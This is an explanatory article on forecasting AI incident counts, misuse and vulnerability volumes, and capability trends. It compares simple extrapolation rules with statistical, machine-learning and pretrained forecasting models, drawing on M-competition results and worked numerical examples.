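# Simple and complex methods for forecasting AI incidents, misuse and capability trends

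## The question, the data and the simple rules

Forecasts of AI incidents, AI misuse and AI capabilities are extrapolations from short series of numbers, such as how many harmful events a database records in a year, how many abuse reports an authority receives in a month, or how long a task the newest models can finish. Some forecasting methods are simple rules, such as repeating the latest number or continuing the latest rate of growth. Others are statistical or machine-learning models with dozens or even millions of parameters. Testing whether the complex models predict these series better than the simple rules is difficult because the series are young, grow fast and depend partly on how people count.

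The answer matters to anyone who plans staffing around such numbers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws, each identified by a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. NIST aimed to analyse every entry until April 2026, when it gave up that goal. NIST (2026) reported that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that it could not keep pace even though it analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. The rise in submissions works out to about 29% a year, compounded. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025, so a planner who had assumed the old growth rate would continue would have been close for that quarter.

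Security teams outside government plan with similar figures. FIRST (2026), the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, offers its yearly CVE forecast to help them decide how much patching capacity to build. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting types of AI incident into phases, from rare through rapidly expanding to endemic, and attaching different policies to each, from early-warning monitoring to mandatory reporting and audits. Under such a scheme, a bad forecast can lead regulators to adopt the wrong policy. On a smaller scale, it can lead a platform to assign too many or too few moderators.

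### Incident counts, misuse volumes and capability measures

Incident counts come from collections such as the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced archive of incidents reported in the media. Abraham and colleagues counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in the database as of October 2025. Yearly totals add only one data point a year, and monthly counts for a single type of incident can be mostly zeros. The 75 self-driving incidents in the database are spread over 128 months, and 57% of those months have none.

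Misuse volumes measure deliberate misuse of AI, such as deepfake frauds or reports of AI-generated abuse material. Counts of newly published software flaws, which attackers and defenders now hunt with AI tools, behave similarly. These totals can be very large, so chance matters less, but they depend heavily on who files the reports. When CVE counts exceeded a February forecast in early 2026, the *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) traced almost all of the gap to two organisations, GitHub and VulnCheck, that had begun numbering many more flaws.

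Capability measures track the AI systems themselves. The best known for trend forecasting is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. New data points arrive when labs release new models, so they are irregularly spaced and jump abruptly. The estimates also depend on which tasks METR has in its collection.

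All of these series have few points, and they grow, jump and undergo changes in how they are measured. A series is nonstationary if its statistical behaviour changes over time. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) formally defines a stationary series as one in which a window of consecutive values has the same probability distribution wherever it falls in the series. Trends, changing variability and structural breaks, which are sudden changes in the process that generates the data, all violate this condition. The paper lists a very short history as a separate difficulty, and AI series are usually both short and nonstationary.

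There is also some doubt about what a forecast of incident counts predicts. A yearly total can double because systems fail more often per use, because people use them twice as much, or because journalists write about them more. Abraham and colleagues argue that the raw count cannot show which of these happened, and they describe their own results as patterns of reporting. This is a serious objection to treating a forecast of incidents as a forecast of harm, but it matters much less to a team that processes the reports and needs to know how many will come in.

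### Three rules and five numbers

Take an invented series of yearly counts: 10, 14, 20, 27, 40. Write y₁ for the first value, y_T for the latest of T values, and h for the number of periods ahead. Three simple rules then give a forecast with no software at all:

- The last-value forecast (also the no-change or naive forecast) is y_T.
- The drift forecast is y_T + h × (y_T − y₁)/(T − 1), the latest value plus the average past change per period.
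- The constant-growth forecast is y_T × (y_T/y₁)^(h/(T − 1)), the latest value multiplied by the average past growth factor.

The last-value forecast for the next year is 40. The past changes are 4, 6, 7 and 13, which average 7.5, so the drift forecast is 47.5. The series has quadrupled in four steps, a factor of about 1.41 per step, so the constant-growth forecast is about 56.6. Constant growth is the drift forecast applied to logarithms, which is why it appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Suppose the next value turns out to be 52.

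| Rule | Forecast | Error | Error in percent | Scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 40 | 12 | 23.1 | 1.6 |
| Drift | 47.5 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 0.6 |
| Constant growth | 56.6 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 0.61 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors over many forecasts. It has the same unit as the series, so an MAE for incidents can't be compared with one for software flaws. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) avoids this problem by dividing each error by the actual value, but it is undefined when the actual count is zero, so it can't be used for the self-driving months above. It also favours low forecasts, because a forecast of a count can be too low by at most 100% but too high by any amount.

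Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed scaled errors because existing measures could be infinite or undefined in ordinary situations. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a forecast's average absolute error by the average absolute error that the last-value forecast would have made one period ahead within the past data. In the example, that divisor is the average of 4, 6, 7 and 13, again 7.5. A MASE below 1 means the forecast's average error was smaller than the last-value forecast's in the past data. Forecasts several periods ahead often have a MASE well above 1, because the divisor comes from forecasting one period ahead, which is easier.

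A scale of this kind keeps readers from overrating a forecast because its error looks small. FIRST reports a MAPE of 7.48% for its yearly forecast of 2025, but as Hewamalage and colleagues point out, we cannot call a percentage error high or low until we know what a simple benchmark would have scored on the same data.

The best simple benchmark depends on the series. If a series is a random walk, meaning that each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise with an average of zero, no method can beat the last-value forecast except by luck. Daily share prices come close to a random walk. A series that has risen every year is much less like one, and the last-value forecast lags it by a full year's growth each time. In the table, its error is more than two and a half times that of either trend rule, though the trend rules are also simple. In R-bloggers' *A forecast ensemble benchmark*,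 the last-value forecast also had the largest errors on the yearly series from the M3 forecasting competition.

If an elaborate model halves the error of the last-value forecast on a growing series, that shows only that the series grows. Armstrong (2001) recommends in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* that forecasters test methods against reasonable alternatives. For a series that multiplies from year to year, the reasonable alternative is a constant growth rate. Published comparisons can obscure which benchmark was used, because "no change" is ambiguous. Green and Armstrong (2015) note in *Simple versus complex forecasting* that some researchers use it to mean no change from the long-term trend.

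The constant-growth forecast depends on the period chosen to measure growth. Using only the latest step, from 27 to 40, gives a growth factor of 1.48, a forecast of 59.3 and a scaled error of 0.97, which is not much better than the last-value forecast's past record. The gap between the trend rules also widens quickly as they forecast further ahead. Four years ahead, drift gives 70 and constant growth gives 160. We can't choose between them from the single outcome of 52, which lies almost exactly halfway between their forecasts for that year.

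### Backtests, intervals and coverage

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so forecasters use backtests. They fit a method to the data up to a past date, forecast what came next and score the result. A fixed-origin backtest does this for one date, while a rolling-origin backtest moves the date forward a step at a time and repeats the test at each step. The extra tests matter when forecasters have only one short series.

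On the invented series, a rolling backtest can forecast the 20, the 27 and the 40, each from the earlier values alone. Constant growth does best, with an MAE of 1.4, compared with 3.8 for drift and 8.7 for the last-value forecast. But growth then slows from about 41% a year to 30%, and constant growth forecasts the next value, 52, no better than drift does. Hewamalage and colleagues note more generally that no model can anticipate an abrupt future shift in level if nothing like it occurs in the data, and that even a rolling backtest will then grossly understate the error to come.

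Backtests also go wrong when they use information from the future. The most common mistake is to judge a method by how closely it follows the data used to fit it. The lecture slides *Introduction to Time Series Analysis* warn that fitted values are often not true forecasts. For example, the drift rule's fitted value for the second year is 10 + 7.5 = 17.5, but the 7.5 was calculated using the 40 from the fifth year. Reporting delays in incident databases cause a subtler version of this problem. The delay averages 170 days for the self-driving incidents, so today's total for an old month includes entries that no forecaster had at the time. A backtest therefore needs the database as it stood when each forecast would have been made.

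A single-number forecast also doesn't show how uncertain it is. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, and its coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside. For the last-value forecast, the usual method adds and subtracts 1.96 times the typical size of past changes (their root mean square, 8.2 here), which gives a 95% interval of about 24 to 56. The 52 falls inside it. But half of that interval is below 40, although the series has never fallen. The method also assumes that changes follow a bell-shaped distribution, which four observations can hardly confirm.

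FIRST gives a median forecast of 59,427 CVEs for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, or roughly half to double the median. Intervals this wide may well be appropriate for series like these, but they are hard to check because a yearly forecast yields only one outcome a year. Four outcomes in a row inside the interval would prove little, since intervals with a true coverage of only 60% would contain all four about 13% of the time. Useful coverage figures therefore need many series or many forecast dates. They also need to be reported with the interval width, because an interval from zero to infinity would always contain the outcome.

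### Overfitting and sophisticated methods

More flexible methods can follow more patterns, so it is natural to expect better forecasts from them. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, explain why this often fails by splitting the expected error of a forecasting method into parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that arises when a method can't represent the real pattern. The last-value forecast has a large bias on a growing series because it assumes no growth. Variance is the error that comes from estimating parameters on one particular sample, including its random quirks; a different sample would have given different parameters and a different forecast. Noise is the variation that no method can predict. Adding parameters usually lowers bias and raises variance, and variance matters more the shorter the series is.

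Their illustration uses London's daily temperatures in 2000. They drew 50 days at random, fitted polynomial curves from degree 1 to degree 12, predicted the remaining days, and repeated this for 5,000 samples. More flexible curves fitted the 50 days better, but as flexibility increased, the error on the other days fell at first and then rose. Curves past that turning point overfit, which means they describe chance variation in the sample and predict badly.

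This problem is severe with only five data points. A polynomial of degree 4 has five parameters, so it passes exactly through 10, 14, 20, 27 and 40. Its forecast for the next year is 70, which is 18 above the actual 52 and worse than repeating the last value. The forecast is also very sensitive to the latest count. If two reports had arrived late and that count were 38 instead of 40, the polynomial's forecast would drop from 70 to 60, the constant-growth forecast from 56.6 to 53.1, and the last-value forecast from 40 to 38. Both trend rules depend entirely on the first and last values, but they amplify a chance change in the latest count far less than the polynomial does.

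A sophisticated method is one with several parameters, or a structure, that the forecaster or the software chooses from the data. Examples include regression on many past values, neural networks and models that switch between hidden states. Abraham and colleagues built a hidden-state model for self-driving incidents, with six states to match their six phases of risk. They wanted to identify the current phase, not forecast next month's count, but their model still illustrates how many parameters such methods can need. With one mean and one variance per state and no constraints, a six-state model has 47 free parameters, which is a lot for 75 incidents. They found their pipeline, and others like it, inadequate for judging risk by itself and left the final decision to expert panels.

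Green and Armstrong instead call a method simple if the people who use the forecasts can understand it, however many variables it has. Using that definition, they collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers, and in 81 of them the simple method was about as accurate as the complex one or more accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the errors of complex methods were 27% larger on average. Green and Armstrong call their own assessments crude. The methods they count as simple include averages of several forecasts and exponential smoothing, which weights recent values more heavily and can include a trend that fades out. Some of these are close to the border between simple and sophisticated when methods are classified by their number of fitted parameters, so the 27% figure is not evidence that just repeating the last value would have done as well.

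## The M competitions

A researcher who compares forecasting methods in a paper chooses the data, the rival methods and the error measure, and usually knows the outcomes already. Forecasting competitions remove most of that freedom. The M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have run since 1982, are in effect very large backtests in which the forecasters can't see the outcomes. The organisers collect many real series and publish all but the last stretch of each one. Entrants forecast the missing values with any method they like, and all are scored in the same way.

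Comparing methods on thousands of series gives much more stable results than comparing them on a handful of AI incident counts. Whether the results apply to AI incidents depends on how similar the series are to the incident counts and on what the winning methods needed to perform well.

### From M1 to M3

The competitions began with a disputed finding. In 1979 Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared forecasting methods on real data and found simple ones at least as accurate as statistically sophisticated ones. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that two simple methods in that study were more accurate than ARIMA models, which predict a series from its own past values, changes and forecast errors and were then the most popular statistical approach. Naive 2, the last-value forecast adjusted for seasonal patterns, was 1.4% more accurate, and single exponential smoothing,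 which has no trend, was 2.61% more accurate.

Statisticians said such results were not possible, and their criticism led Makridakis to organise M1. It covered 1,001 series and 15 methods, plus nine variations. According to the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center's *M1 competition* page, complex methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones, and averaging the forecasts of several methods was, on average, more accurate than using the individual methods. The ranking of methods also changed with the error measure and how far ahead they forecast.

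Paul Newbold objected in 1983 that a single competition could not settle so complex an issue. M1's results give the objection some support, since the ranking of methods depended on the error measure. Later data also support it. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, scored a few simple methods on the yearly series of M3 and M4, moving the cut-off date a year at a time. The order of the methods sometimes changed from one date to the next, and scores varied about as much across M4's 23,000 yearly series as across M3's 645. The objection is not a good defence of complex methods, because later competitions produced much the same result as M1. But it is a reason not to choose a method just because it won once on one series.

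M2, published in 1993, let forecasters work more as they would in a company. They submitted forecasts in three rounds and received new data and feedback in between (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023, *The M6 forecasting competition*). But the organisers masked the data, so the forecasters may not have had a fair chance to use their judgement. The findings resembled those of M1.

M3 (2000) expanded the collection to 3,003 series, and its most accurate entry was a new but still simple method called Theta. Makridakis and Petropoulos report that Theta's error was 2.46 percentage points lower than Naive 2's, 1.31 points lower than single exponential smoothing's and 1 point lower than ARIMA's. The relative reductions were larger. On M3's monthly series, for example, Smyl (2017) lists errors of 13.89% for Theta and 14.98% for ARIMA, which makes Theta's error about 7% lower.

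### Damped trends, Theta and the value of differencing

Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of a series' level. After each new value, the level moves part of the way towards it:

new level = old level + α × (new value − old level)

If α is 1, the level equals the latest value and the method is the last-value forecast. Smaller values of α smooth out noise but make the forecast react more slowly. A version with a trend also updates a running slope in a similar way, and its forecasts continue along a straight line.

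A damped trend multiplies the slope by a factor φ, between 0 and 1, at each further step ahead. For the earlier invented yearly counts of 10, 14, 20, 27 and 40, with a level of 40, a slope of 7.5 and φ = 0.8, the forecast adds 7.5 in the first year, then 6, 4.8 and 3.84. It reaches 62.1 after four years, compared with 70 for the drift forecast, and never passes 77.5.

As originally described, Theta combines a straight trend line through the whole series with a second line that doubles the curvature of the series. The method extrapolates the first line, smooths the second and averages the two forecasts. The result is equivalent to single exponential smoothing plus half the slope of the trend line. The trend line through the invented series rises by 7.3 a year, so if the smoothed level equals the latest value, 40, Theta forecasts 40 + 3.65, or about 43.7.

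To understand why this works, Castle and colleagues built an even simpler version, which adds half the average past change to the last value, plus a small correction based on the latest forecast error. Without the correction, the forecast is the average of the last-value and drift forecasts, which is 43.75 here. Castle and colleagues also recommend working in logarithms for about 97% of M4's yearly series. With the growth rate halved, a series that quadrupled over the past four years is then forecast to double over the next four. The forecast is 47.6 for the next year and 80 after four years, compared with 56.6 and 160 under constant growth.

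Theta estimates the level, the slope and α from the series it is forecasting, but it halves the slope by a fixed rule. That rule is a guess that held up across thousands of other series. It is appealing for short series because it adds some bias but no variance.

Castle and colleagues attribute the success of such methods to the behavior of economic series, which undergo constant small shocks and occasional structural breaks that move them to a new level. They therefore regard forecasting theory that assumes stationarity as irrelevant. When they related each M4 series to its previous value, the coefficients clustered near 1, which means that shocks persisted. They recommend including methods that use differencing, which model the changes in a series instead of its level.

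Suppose, for example, that a monthly count stands at 100 for ten months, then jumps to 200 and stays there. The last-value forecast, the simplest differenced method, misses the jump by 100 and is exactly right from then on. A model that forecasts the historical average still predicts 117 after two months at the new level, and 150 after ten, because the average includes the months at the old level. However, differencing also passes every chance bump in the latest value straight into the forecast. Castle and colleagues therefore recommend including robust forecasts of this kind in an average, and their M4 entry combined autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own past values, with damping and differencing.

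### M4 and the winning hybrid

M4 (2018) used 100,000 time series, from hourly to yearly. According to the University of Nicosia, whose Institute For the Future organised the competition, 248 individuals and teams took part and 50 of them forecast every series. The main benchmark, Comb, was the plain average of three exponential smoothing forecasts: one without a trend, one with a trend and one with a damped trend.

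The organisers scored entries on MASE and on the symmetric MAPE (sMAPE), which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. Despite its name, sMAPE gives a larger error to a forecast that is too low than to one that is too high by the same amount. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 80 scores 22.2% and a forecast of 120 scores 18.2%. MAPE, by contrast, tends to favour low forecasts. The organisers combined the two measures by dividing each score by that of Naive 2 and averaging the ratios, so an overall score of 0.8 means errors about 20% smaller than those of Naive 2.

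In the M4 competition, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical methods. None of the six pure machine-learning entries beat Comb, and only one beat Naive 2. The winning entry did use machine learning, though. Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network and achieved an sMAPE 9.4% lower than Comb's. The second-placed team averaged seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, using weights chosen by a machine-learning algorithm. Both entries also produced 95% prediction intervals with close to the right coverage. The organisers knew of no earlier methods that had done so, as intervals were usually much too narrow.

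Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, fits both parts of the model together. *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022) breaks the procedure into steps:

1. Exponential smoothing formulas, with separate parameters for each series, estimate its current level and seasonal pattern. The model divides these out, so that series of any size look alike.
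2. A neural network, trained on many series at once, predicts how the rescaled series will continue.
3. The model multiplies the level and the seasonal pattern back in, and the final forecast averages several models from separate training runs.

Dividing the invented series by its latest value turns it into 0.25, 0.35, 0.5, 0.675 and 1. A sales or population series with the same shape would give the same five numbers. The network can therefore learn what followed such shapes in other series, including how often fast growth slowed, which the five points alone can't show. Theta halves the slope for every series, while the network's forecast varies with the shape. The network needs a large collection of series to do this.

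Makridakis and Petropoulos concluded that M4 proved complex methods could be much more accurate than simple ones. That is fair for M4 as a whole, but a much simpler entry came sixth. Petropoulos and Svetunkov (2020) describe it in *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models*. They fitted four standard models to each series separately and submitted the median of the forecasts. Their score was only slightly behind that of the second-placed entry.

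### Why averages win, and why equal weights are hard to beat

The gain from averaging follows from a short calculation. Take two forecasts that are right on average, with error variances s1² and s2² and a correlation r between their errors. The error of their plain average has the variance

(s1² + s2² + 2r·s1·s2) / 4

If both variances are 100 and the correlation is 0.5, the variance of the average forecast is (100 + 100 + 100)/4 = 75. The typical error falls from 10 to about 8.7 because the two forecasts sometimes miss in opposite directions and their errors partly cancel. The variance would stay at 100 with a correlation of 1 and fall to 50 with a correlation of 0. In Smyl's list for M3, ARIMA had an error of 14.98% on monthly series and exponential smoothing had 14.15%, while their average had 13.91%.

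Averaging can also reduce accuracy. If the second forecast has a variance of 400 and the correlation is still 0.5, the average has a variance of 175, compared with 100 for the better forecast alone. At that correlation, the average beats the better forecast only if the other's typical error is less than about 30% larger. For this reason, Castle and colleagues advise averaging only "non-poisonous" methods.

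An obvious improvement is to give the better forecast more weight. The weight on the first forecast that minimises the variance is

w = (s2² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

and the second forecast gets 1 − w. Equal variances always give w = 0.5. Now suppose the typical errors are 10 and 12, so the variances are 100 and 144, with a correlation of 0.5. Then w = 84/124, or about 0.68. The best possible variance is 87.1, while equal weights give 91. Perfect knowledge of the variances and the correlation gains only about 4%.

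In practice nobody has that knowledge. Forecasters have to estimate w from past errors, and chance errors in the estimate cost accuracy. If the errors follow a bell curve and there are n past pairs of them, estimating w multiplies the best possible variance by 1 + 1/(n − 2) on average. In this example the result depends heavily on n:

| Method | Expected error variance |
|---|---|
| Better forecast alone | 100 |
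| Equal weights | 91 |
| Weights estimated from 5 past pairs | 116 |
| Weights estimated from 10 past pairs | 98 |
| Weights estimated from 25 past pairs | 90.9 |

Estimated weights need about 25 pairs of past errors to perform as well as equal ones, and with five pairs the forecaster would do better to drop the weaker forecast. This estimation error is a common explanation of the combination puzzle, the finding that plain averages often beat weights that should be optimal. The calculation also favors estimated weights because it assumes that the variances and the correlation stay constant. After a structural break, the method that used to be better may no longer be. Adding more forecasts increases the estimation problem, since each one requires another weight.

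Petropoulos and Svetunkov's median also avoids estimating weights. With four forecasts, it drops the highest and the lowest and averages the other two, so one model that wrongly predicts a decline can't pull the result down. Across all of M4, each individual model's sMAPE was 2.6% to 8.5% higher than the median's. The median and the plain average differed by only 0.3%.

M4's second-placed team gained from unequal weights, but it had 100,000 series from which to learn which weights suit which kind of series. That is far more evidence than five past errors on one series.

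### M5 and M6

M5 (2020) switched to retail sales. Walmart provided more than five years of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten stores, and entrants forecast the next 28 days. Including totals by product, store, state and other groupings, the dataset had 42,840 series, many with days of zero sales. Entrants also received data on prices, promotions and holidays, which M4 had not offered.

*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that, of 5,507 teams, 48.4% beat the last-value forecast, 35.8% beat its seasonal version and only 7.5% beat the best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing. The winner's error, however, was 22.4% lower than that benchmark's, and each of the top 50 teams had an error more than 14% lower. M5 was the first M competition in which all the leading methods were pure machine learning.

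The winner was YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea with little forecasting experience. Im used LightGBM, a program that builds many decision trees in sequence, each one correcting the errors of those before it. Im trained each model on all the sales of one store, or of one category or department within a store, and averaged six of these models with equal weights for each forecast. The second-place team averaged five models and the third-place team averaged 43 neural networks, also with equal weights, although all three had enough data to estimate weights.

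The gains were larger for more aggregated sales, which matters to anyone who forecasts small counts. The top 50 teams improved on the best benchmark by an average of 40% for total sales but only about 3% for sales of individual products, where zeros and chance dominate. For individual products in individual stores, even the winner was only 4.5% better than Croston's method, a decades-old technique for series with many zeros.

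If each team had picked the best of its own submissions, 12.2% of teams would have beaten the best benchmark instead of 7.5%. Makridakis and colleagues suspect that misleading validation scores led teams to choose the wrong submission. Im backtested candidate models on the last four 28-day periods and compared both the average size of their errors and how much those errors varied. One type of model was more accurate on average but less stable, so Im combined it with the steadier type.

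M6 covered financial markets, where simple forecasts are hardest to beat. Starting in March 2022, teams forecast 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds in twelve live four-week rounds. They gave the probability that each asset's return would fall in the lowest fifth of the 100 assets, the next fifth, and so on. The benchmark assigned 20% to each fifth. Teams also submitted a portfolio, which the organisers compared with equal investments in all 100 assets.

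Of the 163 teams that competed for the whole year, 23.3% forecast better than the benchmark, 28.8% built a better portfolio and 6.7% did both. The 11 teams that did both beat the benchmark's forecasts by at most 2.2%. Only three teams beat the benchmark's forecasts in all twelve rounds. Even the 38 teams with better forecasts were overconfident, giving high probabilities to outcomes that happened less often than they had predicted.

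Averaging forecasts did well again. Makridakis and colleagues scored the forecasts with a measure on which lower is better and the benchmark gets 0.16. The average team scored 0.179, but the average of the teams' forecasts beat the benchmark. Averaging only the best few teams' forecasts did better still, although nobody could have known in advance which teams those would be.

### Yearly series and the data that AI forecasters lack

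M4 is the M competition closest to forecasting yearly AI counts, because it had 23,000 yearly series and required forecasts six years ahead. The shortest of these series had 13 values, a length that a yearly count begun in 2018 will not reach until 2030. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, reviewed contests on the data science platform Kaggle and left out one that they considered unsuitable for time series forecasting because its series had at most seven observations each. Many yearly AI series are about that long.

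The yearly results also look different from the overall ones. *N-BEATS* (2019) gives the combined scores by type of series, where 1 equals Naive 2 and lower is better:

| Entry | Yearly | Monthly | All series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl's hybrid (winner) | 0.778 | 0.836 | 0.821 |
| Combination with learned weights (second) | 0.799 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
| Best purely statistical entry | 0.788 | 0.905 | 0.861 |
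| Best pure machine-learning entry | 0.859 | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| N-BEATS, a later neural network | 0.758 | 0.819 | 0.795 |

The hybrid scored 7.6% better than the best statistical entry on monthly data but only 1.3% better on yearly data, where the combination with learned weights did worse than the statistical entry. Petropoulos and Svetunkov's results were similar. On yearly series, three of their four models had errors 11% to 12% higher than the median's, but the fourth, an updated version of Theta, matched the median. N-BEATS, a pure neural network, did beat the statistical entry by about 4% on yearly series. Its designers worked after the organisers had released M4's outcomes, so its result is somewhat weaker evidence than an entry in the competition itself.

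A more serious objection to using these results for AI is that the winners learned from thousands of series. Essentially all of M5's top 50 teams did so, which was easy because the products shared a calendar, shops and many customers. An incident database provides one total and a few categories, some nearly empty. A forecaster who trains a neural network on such data alone has little more information than someone who fits a single curve, but many more parameters to estimate.

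M4 partly answers the objection, because its series were mostly unrelated and the hybrid still gained from them. A model can therefore learn something useful from unrelated series, such as how quickly growth tends to fade. Pretrained forecasting models apply this idea to new series, and pooling is a milder version for groups of related series. But the benefit on M4's yearly data was small, and those series had at least 13 values each.

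Two other features of the competitions limit the comparison. M5's entrants knew future prices and holidays, and adding such information to one family of benchmarks reduced its errors by about 6%. Forecasters of AI incidents don't know next year's AI usage or press coverage. M4 excluded series with many zeros, so it could not have included the monthly self-driving incidents. M5 did include such series, and the elaborate methods gained least on them.

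Growth may be the biggest difference between M4's series and AI-related counts. Damping improves forecasts on average across M4's business and economic series, where fast growth often slows, but AI-related counts can keep growing for longer. For submissions to the National Vulnerability Database, halving the past growth rate would have predicted a rise of about 14% for the first quarter of 2026, less than half the actual rise. Over six years, the horizon of M4's yearly forecasts, the invented series grows by a factor of 8 if its past growth continues and by 2.8 if the rate is halved. That gap is much larger than any between M4's leading entries, so for a fast-growing count the decision about damping matters far more than the choice among the leading methods.

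## Pretrained forecasting models on short growing series

The best M4 entries learned from thousands of series, more than an AI incident database can supply. Pretrained forecasting models, also called time series foundation models, are large neural networks that their developers have already trained on a vast collection of unrelated series. A forecaster gives the model the past values of a new series and gets a forecast without further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting.

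Pretrained forecasting models are the strongest current candidate for a sophisticated method that works with little data. A forecaster with 15 yearly counts does not fit any parameters to them, so there is little risk of overfitting. The main remaining risk is bias, because the model continues a series in ways it learned from its training data, and few series in that data may have grown like AI-related counts.

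### How a pretrained model makes a forecast

Google Research released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026. It has about 330 million parameters and learned from more than a trillion data points, including Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and artificial series. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, describe how it works:

1. The model rescales the series, as Smyl's M4 hybrid does. If the series has a strong trend, the model also subtracts a straight line.
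2. It cuts the series into patches of 32 consecutive values.
3. Twenty layers of a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, relate the patches to one another.
4. For each future period, the model produces nine values, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of what it expects. The middle one, the median, is its single-number forecast.

If a series is too short to fill a patch, the software pads it with zeros and marks the zeros to be ignored. The five invented yearly counts used earlier would fill 5 of the 32 places in a single patch.

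### Benchmark scores and training data

According to *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), three pretrained models beat every statistical and neural baseline listed in a snapshot of GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark with 97 forecasting tasks.

Pretrained forecasting models have their largest advantage on long, regular series. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Chronos-2, a model from Amazon, had an error of 6.7% on seasonal data when given 120 past values and 4.4% when given 624. On the daily price of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, its error one day ahead was 0.82%, no better than the 0.79% of a random walk with drift. At 252 days ahead, its error was 8.64%, against 9.74% for the random walk.

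Some of these scores may be inflated, because the models may have trained on the test data. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 datasets across 22 pretrained models and found that only 6% had never been used to train or fine-tune any of them. Developers rename, rescale and repackage datasets, so overlaps are hard to spot. In documented cases, leaks of test data into training improved test scores by more than 50%.

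A model can also benefit from training on related series that cover the test period. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the German DAX stock index through the 2020 Covid crash. If a tester uses it to forecast the S&P 500 for the same weeks, it can reproduce the crash without having been trained on that index.

TimesFM-3's training data includes Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. The model could therefore score well in a backtest on 2023 AI incidents partly because its training data already covers the surge in public interest in AI. A fair backtest would start after the training data ends, which leaves only 2024 and 2025 as complete years.

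Ebrahim and El-Kotory ran a test of this kind on 101 monthly US economic series, forecasting January 2025 to June 2026. AutoARIMA, which chooses an ARIMA model automatically, had a MASE of 0.54 and TimesFM-3 had 0.61, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Exponential growth

Researchers can avoid leaks entirely by generating new series. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave elementary tests to Chronos-2, Moirai (from Salesforce) and Toto (from the monitoring company Datadog). The tests used 28 types of artificial series, including straight lines, repeating waves, random walks and exponential growth. Each type had 1,024 series of 256 values, and the models forecast the last 48 values from the first 208.

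Chronos-2 continued straight lines almost perfectly, with about 1% of the error from forecasting the historical average. On exponential growth, its error was 24% of that from forecasting the historical average and 37% of that from repeating the last value. Its forecasts were too flat, as the actual values changed 1.9 times as much from step to step. Forecasts from Toto and Moirai were also too flat, with ratios of 1.88 and 2.20 averaged over all trend and periodic series.

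Beating the last-value forecast by 63% is weak evidence of skill on a growing series, because that forecast assumes no growth. Ghoroghchian and colleagues did not run a classical method on the exponential series, though they class these series as solvable by simple regression. The constant-growth forecast would have close to zero error on a noise-free exponential, because it assumes exactly that pattern.

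*Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (Cherifa, 2026) compares a pretrained model with classical methods on artificial trends with added noise. The table shows the slope of each method's forecast over 24 steps, divided by the true slope. A value of 1 means the slope is correct, and 0 means the forecast is flat.

| Method | Straight line | Growth that flattens | Exponential growth |
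|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing with a trend | 1.02 | 1.34 | 0.98 |
| Theta | 0.66 | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| Chronos-Bolt (pretrained) | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Exponential smoothing with this kind of trend forecasts a straight line, so it matched the exponential slope only because the curves bent gently over 24 steps. Even on this mild growth, Chronos-Bolt forecast barely a third of the true rise. Cherifa tested only the small version of the model, and larger ones may do better.

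One possible cause is the rescaling step. A common method subtracts the average of the past values and divides by their standard deviation. For example, the invented yearly counts 10, 14, 20, 27 and 40 become −1.15, −0.77, −0.21, 0.45 and 1.68. If growth continues at the same rate, the count after four more years is 160, which rescales to 13. The network would have to produce a number almost eight times its largest input.

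Ghoroghchian and colleagues tested this explanation by training Chronos-2 further on 100,000 exponential series. Its percentage error on such series fell by more than half, so rescaling doesn't make exponential forecasts impossible. When they trained it on all 28 types together, the typical improvement was under 5%. They suspect the network can't handle all the patterns at once, but say longer training might help.

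The mix of training series probably also contributes. If fast growth usually fades in the training data, a model that minimises its average error will learn to forecast less growth than the input series shows. Cherifa calls this shrinking the trend, and Theta does something similar by a fixed rule.

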